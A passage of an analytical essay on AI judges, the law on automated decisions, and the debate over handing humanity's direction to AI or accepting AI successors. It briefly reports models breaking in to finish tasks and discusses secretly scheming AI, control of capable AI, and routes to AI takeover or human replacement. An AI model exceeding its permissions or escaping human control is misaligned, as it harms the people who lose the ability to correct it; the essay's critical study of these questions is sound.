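A government could too easily remove or alter an AI judge. Many countries make judges hard to dismiss so that a government can't remove those who rule against it. A government that dislikes acquittals would have to replace hundreds of judges, and people would notice. If one AI replaced them all, a ministry could change the AI's instructions overnight. To be as independent as the judges it replaced, an AI would need protection from the government, a way for the public to remove it, and an outside body to approve every update.

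### Albania's minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI called Diella minister for artificial intelligence and promised that it would make public tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun in January as a chatbot that helped people use government services online. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) notes that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, so the appointment was largely symbolic. A presidential decree had made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister.

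Rama soon described a much smaller role. Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella* quotes him as saying, "Diella does not make decisions". In February, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reported that Diella was still a chatbot. An IT expert told Shehu that there was no public evidence it had become an autonomous decision-maker. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, was suing the government for €1 million. She said she had agreed to appear as an online assistant and learned from television that her likeness was being used for a minister.

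Prosecutors have also accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking bribes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). As of August, nobody had been indicted, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The case still shows that an incorruptible program would achieve little if the people who wrote its instructions could be bribed.

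In September 2026 Rama told the United Nations that no machine carries democratic legitimacy. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports him as saying that every public decision must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer for it. The government Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* reports that on 17 November he said Diella was still being prepared for work on tenders. He said it would gather companies' details from more than 40 public registers, and people would still make the decisions.

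According to the same speech, contracts awarded without competition fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the year before it was given. If those figures are right, Albania had removed much of the opportunity for favouritism by ordinary means before Diella had a working role in tenders.

Reports of AI judges also tend to be exaggerated. The Nation (2026) writes that Estonia uses them for small claims, and Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia had earlier described an Estonian pilot for disputes below €7,000. But in 2022 Estonia's justice ministry denied that it was developing an AI judge. Chinese courts use AI widely to find similar cases and draft documents, but the Supreme People's Court ruled in 2022 that judges must make the decisions. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, warn that courts in China and in common-law countries use words such as "transparency" and "fairness"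 for very different practices, so similar promises about AI may not mean similar practices.

The closest thing to an AI judge may be in private arbitration. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both sides must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews the award before issuing it.

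### What the law allows

A judge who wanted to hand Smith's case to an AI would face an old legal rule that a delegate may not delegate further. The public gave her the power to sentence because of her qualifications and the way she was chosen, so she must make the decision herself, though she can ask a clerk for research or a draft.

The rule doesn't always protect the citizen. An Australian taxpayer received a letter that an official had produced from a computer template. It appeared to waive the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. In 2018 the Federal Court held by a majority that the letter was not a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so he had to argue about the interest again.

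A legislature can usually change a rule that requires a human to make a decision. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for a computer program to make certain decisions and treats them as the minister's own. Courts are harder to automate where a constitution gives judicial power to judges, as Germany's does, because an ordinary statute might not be enough to transfer that power.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A separate 2016 directive, which covers criminal courts, also forbids such decisions unless a law permits them and at least lets the person obtain human intervention. European law therefore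 doesn't give Smith an absolute right to a human judge.

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems that help courts interpret facts or apply the law as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can understand their limits, ignore their output and stop them. Another article requires whoever uses them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's preamble states that humans must still make the final decisions in court.

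Parts of the Act have applied since February 2025, but Article 14 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for systems like these to as late as December 2027. A defendant sentenced in December 2026 therefore can't safely rely on Article 14, and the older data protection rules offer more reliable protection.

Hietsch's *The Ethical Case for Algorithmic Adjudication* summarises Aziz Huq's argument that there is no absolute right to a human decision. Huq suggests that people may do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine. He is probably correct about parking fines. But in Smith's case, calibration can't settle how to weigh his remorse against a death, and Smith has reason to want a person who will take responsibility for that choice.

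### When a signature is empty

The easiest way to satisfy these laws is to let the AI write the sentence and have a judge sign it. If she has forty drafts to approve in six hours and needs half an hour to read a file properly, she can read twelve and signs the other twenty-eight on trust. Whenever she disagrees and spends an hour writing her own sentence, she can read two fewer files.

A human judge may lack the knowledge to disagree with a computer. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices, of offences such as theft and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. Human judges or magistrates sat in every case, but the courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the sub-postmasters couldn't examine the system. Parliament quashed most of the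 convictions in 2024.

Even a judge with enough time and knowledge may suffer for disagreeing with the AI. If Smith later kills someone, she can say that she relied on the approved system if she followed its advice, but the newspapers will blame her if she gave him a lighter sentence than it recommended. A court that asks judges to justify only their departures from the AI's advice adds to the pressure to agree, particularly for a junior judge hoping for promotion.

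In October 2025 an appeal court in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a robbery conviction because the judge had left in his ruling a line that a chatbot had evidently written. The chatbot had told him that the edited passage was ready to copy and paste. He had signed the judgment, but the appeal court couldn't tell whether he had done the reasoning, which probably nobody would have questioned if he had deleted the line.

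The public may not distinguish thorough human review from minimal review either. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. When a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, participants saw the procedure as being as fair as a purely human one, even if the review was minimal. Human review closed the perceived fairness gap fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. A ministry that wanted only public acceptance could get it by having a judge spend nine minutes on the review. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate.

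In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that when a German agency calculates a credit score and a bank draws strongly on it, producing the score can itself be the automated decision, even though the bank formally decides on the loan. The same reasoning would suggest that an AI sentences a defendant if the judge almost always follows its recommendation.

More training may not be enough for judges to oversee AI systems used in court. Banks (2026) concludes in *Judges-in-the-loop?* that overseeing these systems under the AI Act is too big a task for judges alone. A judge can notice that a sentence is wrong for a defendant, but she can't tell from his file that the AI is harsher in one region than another. Specialists need to compare thousands of cases to find such patterns.

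For individual sentences, a court could have the judge hear Smith and write down a provisional sentence before she sees the AI's, so that she has her own view to compare with it. This would give up much of the time saving that made the AI attractive, so a court might reserve it for cases in which someone could go to prison.

The court also needs to know whether the judge is checking the AI's drafts. If she agrees with the AI 99% of the time, the AI may be excellent or she may have stopped reading. To find out, the court could occasionally give her a draft with a deliberate mistake, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name, and have a colleague withdraw the draft if she signs it.

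## Whether humanity should let AI set its direction

If a court finds its judges signing whatever an AI drafts, it can slow them down or drop the system. If humanity deferred to AI in the same way, no higher authority could step in. The handoverists who want AI to set humanity's direction still think this is the role most worth handing over, because people's worst mistakes are likely to be in their largest decisions.

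The fullest argument for this view is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a personal guest post that the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote while visiting Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. He wants AI to make most high-stakes decisions, but only AI that thinks hard about ethics and changes its values when it finds good reasons to. He fears some other handovers as much as his opponents do, because an AI might permanently preserve the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century, or profit-seeking AIs with no moral aims might end up with most of the world's resources.

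### Virtue, intellect and speed

Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI could make better decisions than people for three reasons. It could be more virtuous, because evolution shaped people without regard to morality, whereas developers can aim for compassion and honesty from the start. It could be more intelligent, which would help with problems such as dividing the resources of space without wasting them on competition. And it could be faster, which matters if technology begins to change so quickly that people can't make good decisions in time.

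He finds today's models already nicer and more reflective than people. If Claude were coherent enough to be president, he suspects he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. But conversation is a poor test of how something will use power, as Hubinger and colleagues showed with the model they trained. A president shows her character when she has to choose between keeping a promise and winning the next election, and Claude has never faced that choice.

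The argument from intellect is stronger, since dividing up a galaxy involves physics and strategy as well as values. AI would cause most of the rush that people couldn't keep up with, so the argument from speed holds only if people fail to slow AI down.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues from history, quoting the philosopher Evan Williams's challenge to name a past society that did not oppress people for some irrelevant trait, start needless wars or torture prisoners. He thinks it would be suspicious if present society were the first to avoid serious moral error. His main example is wild animals, which make up almost all sentient beings. Most decisions give their suffering no weight, and he thinks this is because most people have never considered it. An AI that considered the ethics of every large decision would at least avoid doing wrong through inattention.

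This is a good reason to want such an AI's advice, but a weaker reason to give it the final say. Enslaved people knew that slavery was wrong long before most slave owners admitted it, and slavery lasted partly because the people who saw the error had no power to correct it. If AI made every large decision, people who noticed a mistake would again depend on the decision-maker to listen.

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that advice would be enough, because people would ignore the advice they most needed. For example, many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. He also compares a human veto over a superintelligence to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison works when people and the AI share a goal and disagree only about how to reach it, as the beginner and Carlsen do. But if the AI's goal is to fill a galaxy with happy digital minds and people would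 rather leave the galaxy alone, they may not be making the kind of mistake a beginner makes in chess.

### Six conditions

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over most critical decisions until AI met six conditions:

1. Alignment: strong evidence that the AI isn't secretly scheming, either from good behaviour in important situations where it could have misbehaved or from examining its inner workings.
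2. Philosophical aptitude: a real interest in moral truth, a willingness to hold views that people don't hold, and skill that professional philosophers might rate above that of the best humans.
3. No lock-in: a readiness to change its values in response to new evidence.
4. Coherence: stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which he says current models lack.
5. Intelligence: "immense cognitive superiority" over people before it takes most decisions.
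6. Testing: success in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then a period in which people make most high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI.

By his own account, then, nobody should hand these decisions to a current model. When readers of Forethought's newsletter doubted that AI could reason morally, he replied that his claim depended on having guarantees that it could.

The second condition may be the hardest to check. A hospital can count deaths to judge a medical AI, but philosophers have no agreed answers against which to judge an AI's ethics. They would learn nothing from an AI that agreed with them, and might not be able to tell whether one that disagreed had made a discovery or a mistake. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1600 and test whether it could work out what was wrong with slavery. Success would be encouraging, but the test depends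 on researchers already knowing which answer they want, and they won't know that for the questions that matter most.

A reader of the essay asked whether an AI that concluded human values were mistaken would still count as aligned. Bentham's Bulldog avoids a contradiction by having people instruct the AI to pursue whatever is objectively best or, if nothing is, a reasonable compromise among human values. An AI could then follow its instructions perfectly while doing something that appals nearly everyone. But people would lose a useful warning, since appalling goals are one of the main signs that an AI has gone wrong.

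Some safety researchers take nearly the opposite view of how intelligent the AI should be. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that as AI improves, avoiding reliance on its judgement becomes less practical, and controlling a sufficiently capable AI becomes infeasible. It therefore recommends deferring to AI that is only slightly more capable than the job requires. But the job Redwood Research has in mind is managing the dangers of AI, including building safer successors, while Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to decide what the future is for. Someone could accept the smaller transfer as an emergency measure and still refuse the larger one.

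Testing an AI in a company would be informative, but competitors, customers and courts restrain companies. An AI might behave well there because of those restraints, which could no longer stop it once it fully controlled humanity's direction.

Bentham's Bulldog expects handover to come gradually, as AI takes over more decisions because it makes them better. He thinks someone could still check the conditions, because society would have to make some separate, deliberate choices along the way, such as giving AI control of the legal system. That seems right about courts. But a company that replaces its managers with AI to keep up with a rival won't first have philosophers evaluate the replacement, and enough such companies could shift most economic power to AI before any legislature voted on it. He also suggests building virtuous AI from the start, so that the AI that gradually takes over already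 has good values. This would help more, but developers would have to do it before anyone knew how to test for the second condition.

### What the stakes can justify

Even a small chance of a very good future could be worth taking if the alternative were poor enough. Bentham's Bulldog compares a world optimised for the right values, a world optimised for a compromise among reasonable values, and an unguided world that nobody optimises for any particular values. He guesses that the compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of the best one, and the unguided world less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. By these guesses, an unguided human future has less than a hundredth of the value of the best one.

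Let s be the value of a successful handover, f the value of a failed one and h the value of the future if people stay in charge. The handover has a higher expected value than human control if its chance of success is greater than:

(h − f) / (s − f)

He expects a successful handover to reach the best world if there are objective moral truths, and the compromise world if there are not. With h at 0.01 and the compromise at its upper limit of 0.1, the required chance of success is:

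| A failed handover is worth | Success is worth 1 | Success is worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| −0.1 | 10% | 55% |
| −1 | 50.5% | 92% |

If the worst outcome is an empty universe, worth 0, people should accept a 1% chance of the best world. But if failure could be as bad as success would be good, they need better than even odds of success, and if success would bring only the compromise, they need to be nearly certain.

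Even an honest, brilliant AI could bring about an outcome worth less than nothing if it settled on the wrong theory of how many people there should be. According to totalism, the best population is the one with the most total well-being, which might mean huge numbers of lives barely worth living. Under critical-level theories, an extra life makes the world better only if it is good enough to pass some threshold. Bentham's Bulldog points out that if a critical-level theory is correct, the totalist's ideal world might be actively bad. An AI that settled on totalism could then fill the galaxy with lives that made it worse.

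Human control could also end badly. He fears that people might spread factory farming to other planets or mistreat vast numbers of digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers). If a future under human control is worth −0.5 and a failed handover −1, a handover needs only a 25% chance of success to match it. So the calculation depends heavily on which disasters people think are more likely.

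It depends even more on the guess of 0.01. Bentham's Bulldog can treat an ordinary good future as nearly worthless only because he assumes value keeps rising with the number of happy beings, so a civilisation that leaves most of space empty misses almost all the possible value. Someone who thinks a few billion people living well for a very long time would already achieve most of what matters might value the human future at 0.8. On that view, the handover would need at least an 80% chance of success, even if failure had a value of zero rather than a negative value.

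### Handing over later

The calculation compares handing over with never doing so, but people could also wait. Suppose an AI available today had a 60% chance of success, and ten more years of research would raise that to 90%. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, handing over today is worth 0.2 and handing over in ten years is worth 0.8. The main risk of waiting is that people might never hand over, an outcome worth 0.01. Waiting is better unless the chance of never handing over is above about 76%. If failure is worth 0 instead, that threshold falls to about 34%.

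The delay matters very little on the scale Bentham's Bulldog uses. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of losing the whole future would justify a delay of more than ten million years. So the enormous stakes that make handover attractive also make it worth waiting for a safer one. Bentham's Bulldog says his essay is mainly about whether to hand over, not when, but he worries that preventing handover in the short term could mean it never happens.

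The best-known plan for waiting is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. *AI 2040* presents its scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Rodriguez and Cox, writing up an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, describe about a decade of slower and more transparent development, meant to give people time to solve alignment, share out the benefits of AI and avoid concentrating power in a few hands.

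Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal. The United States and China would regulate the most advanced AI together, so that neither had to cut corners on safety for fear that the other was racing ahead. Such a deal would weaken the argument that people must hand over control to AI because events are moving too fast for them.

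The deal could also fail because one side cheats or withdraws. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz does not endorse the plan as written and sees many potential problems, but thinks its details deserve serious work. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander presents it as a chance for people to tell their children honestly that they rose to the occasion.

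Delaying a handover by ten years would not settle who has the right to agree to it. Americans would elect at least two presidents between 2030 and 2040 and could vote for candidates who opposed the handover, but Chinese citizens would have no similar choice.

### Whose say would count

The most obvious objection to the proposal is that people would lose their say in how the world is run. Bentham's Bulldog replies first that human control might deny a say to far more beings. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, though he warns against taking the number literally. If those minds are conscious and people give them no rights, nearly everyone who will ever live will have no say. One of his preferred routes to handover is therefore to let AIs vote. They would eventually outnumber people and so make nearly all the decisions, much as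 each generation takes over from the last.

But a company can retrain its models in a way that people can't rewrite their children's minds. In a country with 200 million human voters, a company that could run 300 million digital citizens would control a majority of the votes. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised this danger, and Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs under a company's influence would not be the virtuous ones he had in mind. The reader replied that the company could make them virtuous until they had the vote and then change them. That reply is convincing, because an AI's good character doesn't prevent whoever can retrain it from changing that character.

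In the essay, Bentham's Bulldog suggests two protections. Countries could build the ruling AI together, or governments could hand power to AIs from several companies and act only when all of them agreed. Human and AI investigators would look for collusion. Requiring agreement would make it harder for one company to seize control, but it wouldn't remove errors that the models share. For example, most of Kelly and colleagues' models got the spatial puzzle wrong.

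He also argues that a say in government may be valuable mainly for the decisions it produces, which is Arneson's view of authority. Most people see nothing wrong with keeping children from voting, or with leaving cancer treatment to people who know about cancer. He adds that if losing a vote is a serious wrong, AIs that reason well about ethics will know this and leave people more freedom. But people's freedom would then depend on the AI's opinion of it, and Sparrow objected to a kind master for the same reason.

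### Strange values and a share of space

An AI that found the moral truth might still build a world that people would hate. Bentham's Bulldog answers that human values will change beyond recognition anyway, as they have since ancient Egypt. Preventing this would mean preserving present values forever, and people today would not want the Egyptians to have done that with theirs. He would rather new values came from careful thought than from whatever spreads fastest.

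This is a fair reply to anyone who wants nothing to change. But people who fear an AI's values may care about how human values change as well as what they become. As Europeans gradually stopped believing that heretics should be burned, they argued about it, and their children grew up hearing the arguments. If an AI reached its conclusions alone and then acted on them, people would be living by values they had no part in forming.

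He also compares moral truth to a warning about poison. Someone about to drink from a poisoned glass has a reason to stop even if she doesn't know it is poisoned, because she would stop if she knew. He thinks people likewise have reason to want what they would want after better reflection. A reader asked an AI to criticize the essay, and the AI's answer included a good objection to this comparison. Learning about the poison helps the drinker stay alive, which she already wanted, whereas moral reflection might change what she wants. She may have no reason to accept that change unless she already believes in objective moral truths.

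Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which people would have complete control of the solar system and a large amount of other resources, while AI would use the rest of the universe for whatever matters most morally. The human share would be tiny, since the Milky Way alone has at least a hundred billion stars, but the Sun gives out about twenty trillion times as much energy as people now use. Most people have no plans for distant galaxies, so both sides could get nearly everything they wanted.

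The offer is appealing, but people could not enforce it. If the AI later decided that the Sun's energy could do more good elsewhere, people would have only one planetary system with which to resist an AI that had the resources of the galaxy. He accepts that the division would leave people free to keep making moral mistakes near home, which might persuade a morally serious AI to intervene.

The proposal also weakens the case for deciding soon. He points out that distant resources will take a very long time to reach. If most of the value lies there, people could spend decades on the question and lose almost nothing, as long as nobody launched ships to claim those resources in the meantime.

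He accepts that an early handover should be reversible, and suggests a legal process like a constitutional convention through which people could take power back. But he doubts that keeping power in human hands is more cautious, because people have also locked in bad institutions for centuries. Although a dictator with obedient AI could be very hard to remove, people who are still in charge can hand over next year if they were wrong to wait, while a superintelligence has to agree to hand power back. A commenter on *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* adds that keeping human institutions is probably not enough to let people take power back, because a parliament that had decided nothing important for fifty years would be out of practice, like a surgeon who had not operated for ten.

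### Five forms of AI rule

In *Against Against Handover*, an essay from October 2026, Scott Alexander describes five forms of handover, a wider range than the single ruling machine that opponents often picture. He calls them Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* that Alexander thinks people should keep putting their own interests first, but that putting aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best.

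The first four names suggest limited arrangements. Kemal Atatürk founded modern Turkey, and the Turkish army later overthrew elected governments in the name of his principles. An AI following that model would presumably let politicians govern until they crossed some line. President Claude suggests an AI in an existing office, and a Parliament of Angels suggests a group of AIs. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.

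An AI that rarely interferes may still be impossible to remove. An AI night watchman has to be stronger than anyone it might need to stop, and Turkey's generals decided for themselves when to intervene. A president might make far more decisions but leave office after four years. Anyone comparing these forms should therefore ask who can dismiss the AI before asking how much it will do.

Alexander also compares the state to a service provider. On that view, people should care how well a government keeps them safe and prosperous, just as they care whether the electricity stays on, but they needn't care whether humans run the government. This is a reasonable view of much of what states do, such as issuing passports. But a customer puts up with a bad electricity company partly because she can switch to another or vote for someone who will regulate it. She could do neither if an AI had final authority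 over everything.

In the fifth form, people build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Alexander as saying he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Given his assumptions, this preference is hard to fault, since any instructions people added would probably make things worse.

The difficulty lies in the condition that people "satisfy themselves" that such an AI is benevolent. Teslo, a scientist and writer, asks how they could ever determine this. The AI's makers would be risking everyone's future on their own judgment, while the tools for looking inside a model are still unreliable. A benevolent AI might also decline the job. If people are better off running their own affairs, an AI that understood this would leave most decisions to them, so people would hand over much less than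 the request suggested.

### A future that people expect

Teslo's main objection is that even in a good outcome, people would be "comfortably maintained" in a civilisation they no longer had any say in directing. She can't see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to such a future. She also finds it strange that AI companies warn of human extinction yet offer no clear account of the good future that is supposed to justify the risk.

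Bentham's Bulldog partly answers this by proposing that AI take over through rights and voluntary deals, which are ways of seeking consent. But nobody has asked most of the people who would have to live with the result, and a vote held once AI already runs the economy might come too late to change the outcome.

Three weeks after moving to San Francisco, Teslo wrote about someone at a large AI company who called permanent rule by AI "not my preferred outcome" but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. This person also thought that nobody could stop superintelligence from being built. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo as saying that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they can't stop by themselves. If she is right, some people support handover only because they despair of coordination, and they would no longer support it if there were a workable treaty.

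Dean Ball calls this attitude the silent consensus. He says he despises it and thinks the people who share it have overestimated how fast AI will displace everyone else. According to The Harvard Crimson, he argues that someone who held this view five or ten years ago and learned what today's AI can do would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That gap is good evidence that institutions change more slowly than technology, but weaker evidence about how much they will eventually change, since a company can take years to reorganise around a new machine and still do so.

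Ball also says his view would be proved wrong if companies run entirely by AI began to beat those run by people. In that case, he thinks, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". His view is easier to test than most in this dispute, because anyone can watch whether such companies appear and win. He hopes people will use AI to extend their own abilities, and complains that the industry lacks a positive vision of its future institutions. In his published lecture, Ball says he speaks for himself and not necessarily for OpenAI.

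Bentham's Bulldog also argues from inevitability. He thinks AI will become so much more capable than people that competition will eventually push them out of most decisions, so the only question is what kind of AI takes over. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that handover is easy to oppose in principle but that organisations have tended to succeed by giving more of themselves to AI. Both may be right about the pressure, but an eventual handover is no reason to hand over now. Even if handover were certain to come in 2100, people would still have decades of decisions to make, including how to prepare for it.

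### Plans for staying in charge

AI companies have begun to offer alternatives. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could comply by holding AI back or by helping people catch up. The expansion of human abilities that Ball hopes for would help people catch up, as would the technology for connecting brains to computers that Elon Musk has backed. But brains improve slowly, so for many years developers would mostly have to hold AI back. Somebody would also have to measure the gap. If an AI is far better than people at mathematics and worse at running a laboratory, the size of its lead depends on how much each ability counts, and companies would have a strong interest in how that is decided.

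In a post, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, describes how people might keep control. Developers would use AI to monitor other AI and keep aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never became strong enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls the post excellent of its type, but notes that the plan requires a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Both expect people to lose control quickly on the current path.

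Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Such a rule might have prevented that summer's break-ins by models trying to finish their tasks. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Even if the code works, it governs only how Microsoft's models behave. Hospitals would still have to decide whether to keep their surgeons, and customers could still choose a rival's AI that asks for permission less often.

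Mowshowitz writes that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is deeply unpopular but have nothing better to offer, so they speak of democracy and hope someone will work out the details. He calls this "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks the alternatives he has seen would either turn out worse than handover or collapse. The only one he considers less doomed is not building superintelligence.

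He is right that disliking an outcome doesn't prevent it. But the same standard counts against handover, which also has no agreed way to verify an AI's values, no protection against whoever can rewrite them, and no procedure for consent. AI 2040 goes further than most proposals because it names the governments that would have to act and what they would gain, but it too needs two rivals to cooperate for a decade.

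Parekh would avoid both a single ruler and a ban. He expects billions of AIs to work for eight billion people, with no single system in charge. That would make it harder for any one AI to take over, but it doesn't address the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that people could lose their influence even if every AI did as its owner asked.

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, rejects the way both sides describe the choice, arguing that humans never had control of their future and so can't lose it to AI. Much of this is true. Nobody chose the Industrial Revolution, and one voter among 150 million has almost no chance of deciding an election. But people have sometimes changed course together. They eradicated smallpox by 1980, and after 1987 they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Even if nobody controls the future now, handing control to AI would still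 make a difference, because people might then need its permission to protect themselves.

### What people say they want

Williams calls handover extremely unpopular with the public, but poll results depend on the question asked. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked people in eleven countries whether they would replace some of their members of parliament with an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour, as were 75% of Chinese respondents, while 60% of Americans were against. Many respondents may have been judging politicians rather than algorithms, and the proposal would leave the remaining human members able to outvote the algorithm.

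People are much more cautious about superintelligence. In a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proved safe and controllable, while only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and chose the questions, but the gap is too large for the wording to explain all of it. Most of the 64% might still accept an AI that passed Bentham's Bulldog's six tests, since many of them wanted proof of safety rather than a permanent ban. But they also wanted it to be controllable, and an AI designed so that nobody could overrule it would not meet that condition.

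Researchers' views are less clear. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of them, in which 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Because the question grouped severe disempowerment with extinction as a disaster, the answers don't show how many researchers would welcome a gentle handover. Parekh says Teslo's estimate of 30 to 40% support in the AI safety community applies to people outside the large companies, and she thinks the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. That is an impression from conversations, not a poll. If it is even roughly right, the people with the most influence over whether a handover happens favor one much more than the people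 who would have to live under it.

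## Whether humanity should welcome being replaced

Replacement would mean that eventually no people were left and AI carried on without them. This differs from AI running the world, since an AI that did so might keep eight billion people alive and comfortable for thousands of years. Successionists think replacement could be right, and some look forward to it.

AI rule and the replacement of humanity can each happen without the other. People might govern themselves until the last of them died of old age, leaving their cities to machines that had never given them an order. Someone who opposes AI rule because people would lose their say could not object to this outcome on the same grounds, and would have to decide whether it matters that there are no more people.

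### From mind children to worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave successionism its best-known image, intelligent machines as humanity's children, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 and exceed it by 2050. He called them "children of our minds" and thought people would want them to get ahead, as parents want their children to. According to a summary in The Futurist (1999), he expected people to have a long, idyllic retirement, though robots might surpass them so far that people ended up like pets or animals in a nature preserve. Much of the image's appeal depends on his prediction that the machines would "share our goals and values", which greater intelligence does not guarantee.

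At Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, according to a news report quoted in Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Musk replied that he was pro-human. In October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) reports that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people, though he may only have meant that people could be proud of such a legacy.

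Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism in 2022 to speed up AI, says the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes him while describing a more explicit version of the idea, the "worthy successor" proposed by Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm. According to Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Faggella defines this as an entity more capable, more intelligent and better able to survive than all of humanity, and "(subsequently)" of greater moral value. "Subsequently" assumes that moral value follows from these abilities, but bacteria survive better than people do, and nobody thinks that makes them more valuable. Faggella expects people to fade out soon after such an AI arrives. He doubts they will have much control over this, but hopes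 for "a nice way of bowing out".

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers she quoted. Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying this flame but perhaps not the best one. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI has learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in some sense. But few people would think that having their diary outlive them made up for dying.

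Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and Samuel concludes that the view is not fringe. But attendance is weak evidence of belief. For example, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him, which would make the view a minority one elsewhere.

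Some of the guests hoped to merge with AI rather than be replaced by it. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the term "AI successionism" hides people like them, who reject AI successors but still want "posthumans", transformed versions of themselves, to replace the biological species. For someone who would rather stay as she is, being replaced by posthumans may be much the same as being replaced by AI. Alexander also doubts that merging would let people keep up. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing.

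### A forecast and a welcome

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he argued for succession in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
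2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

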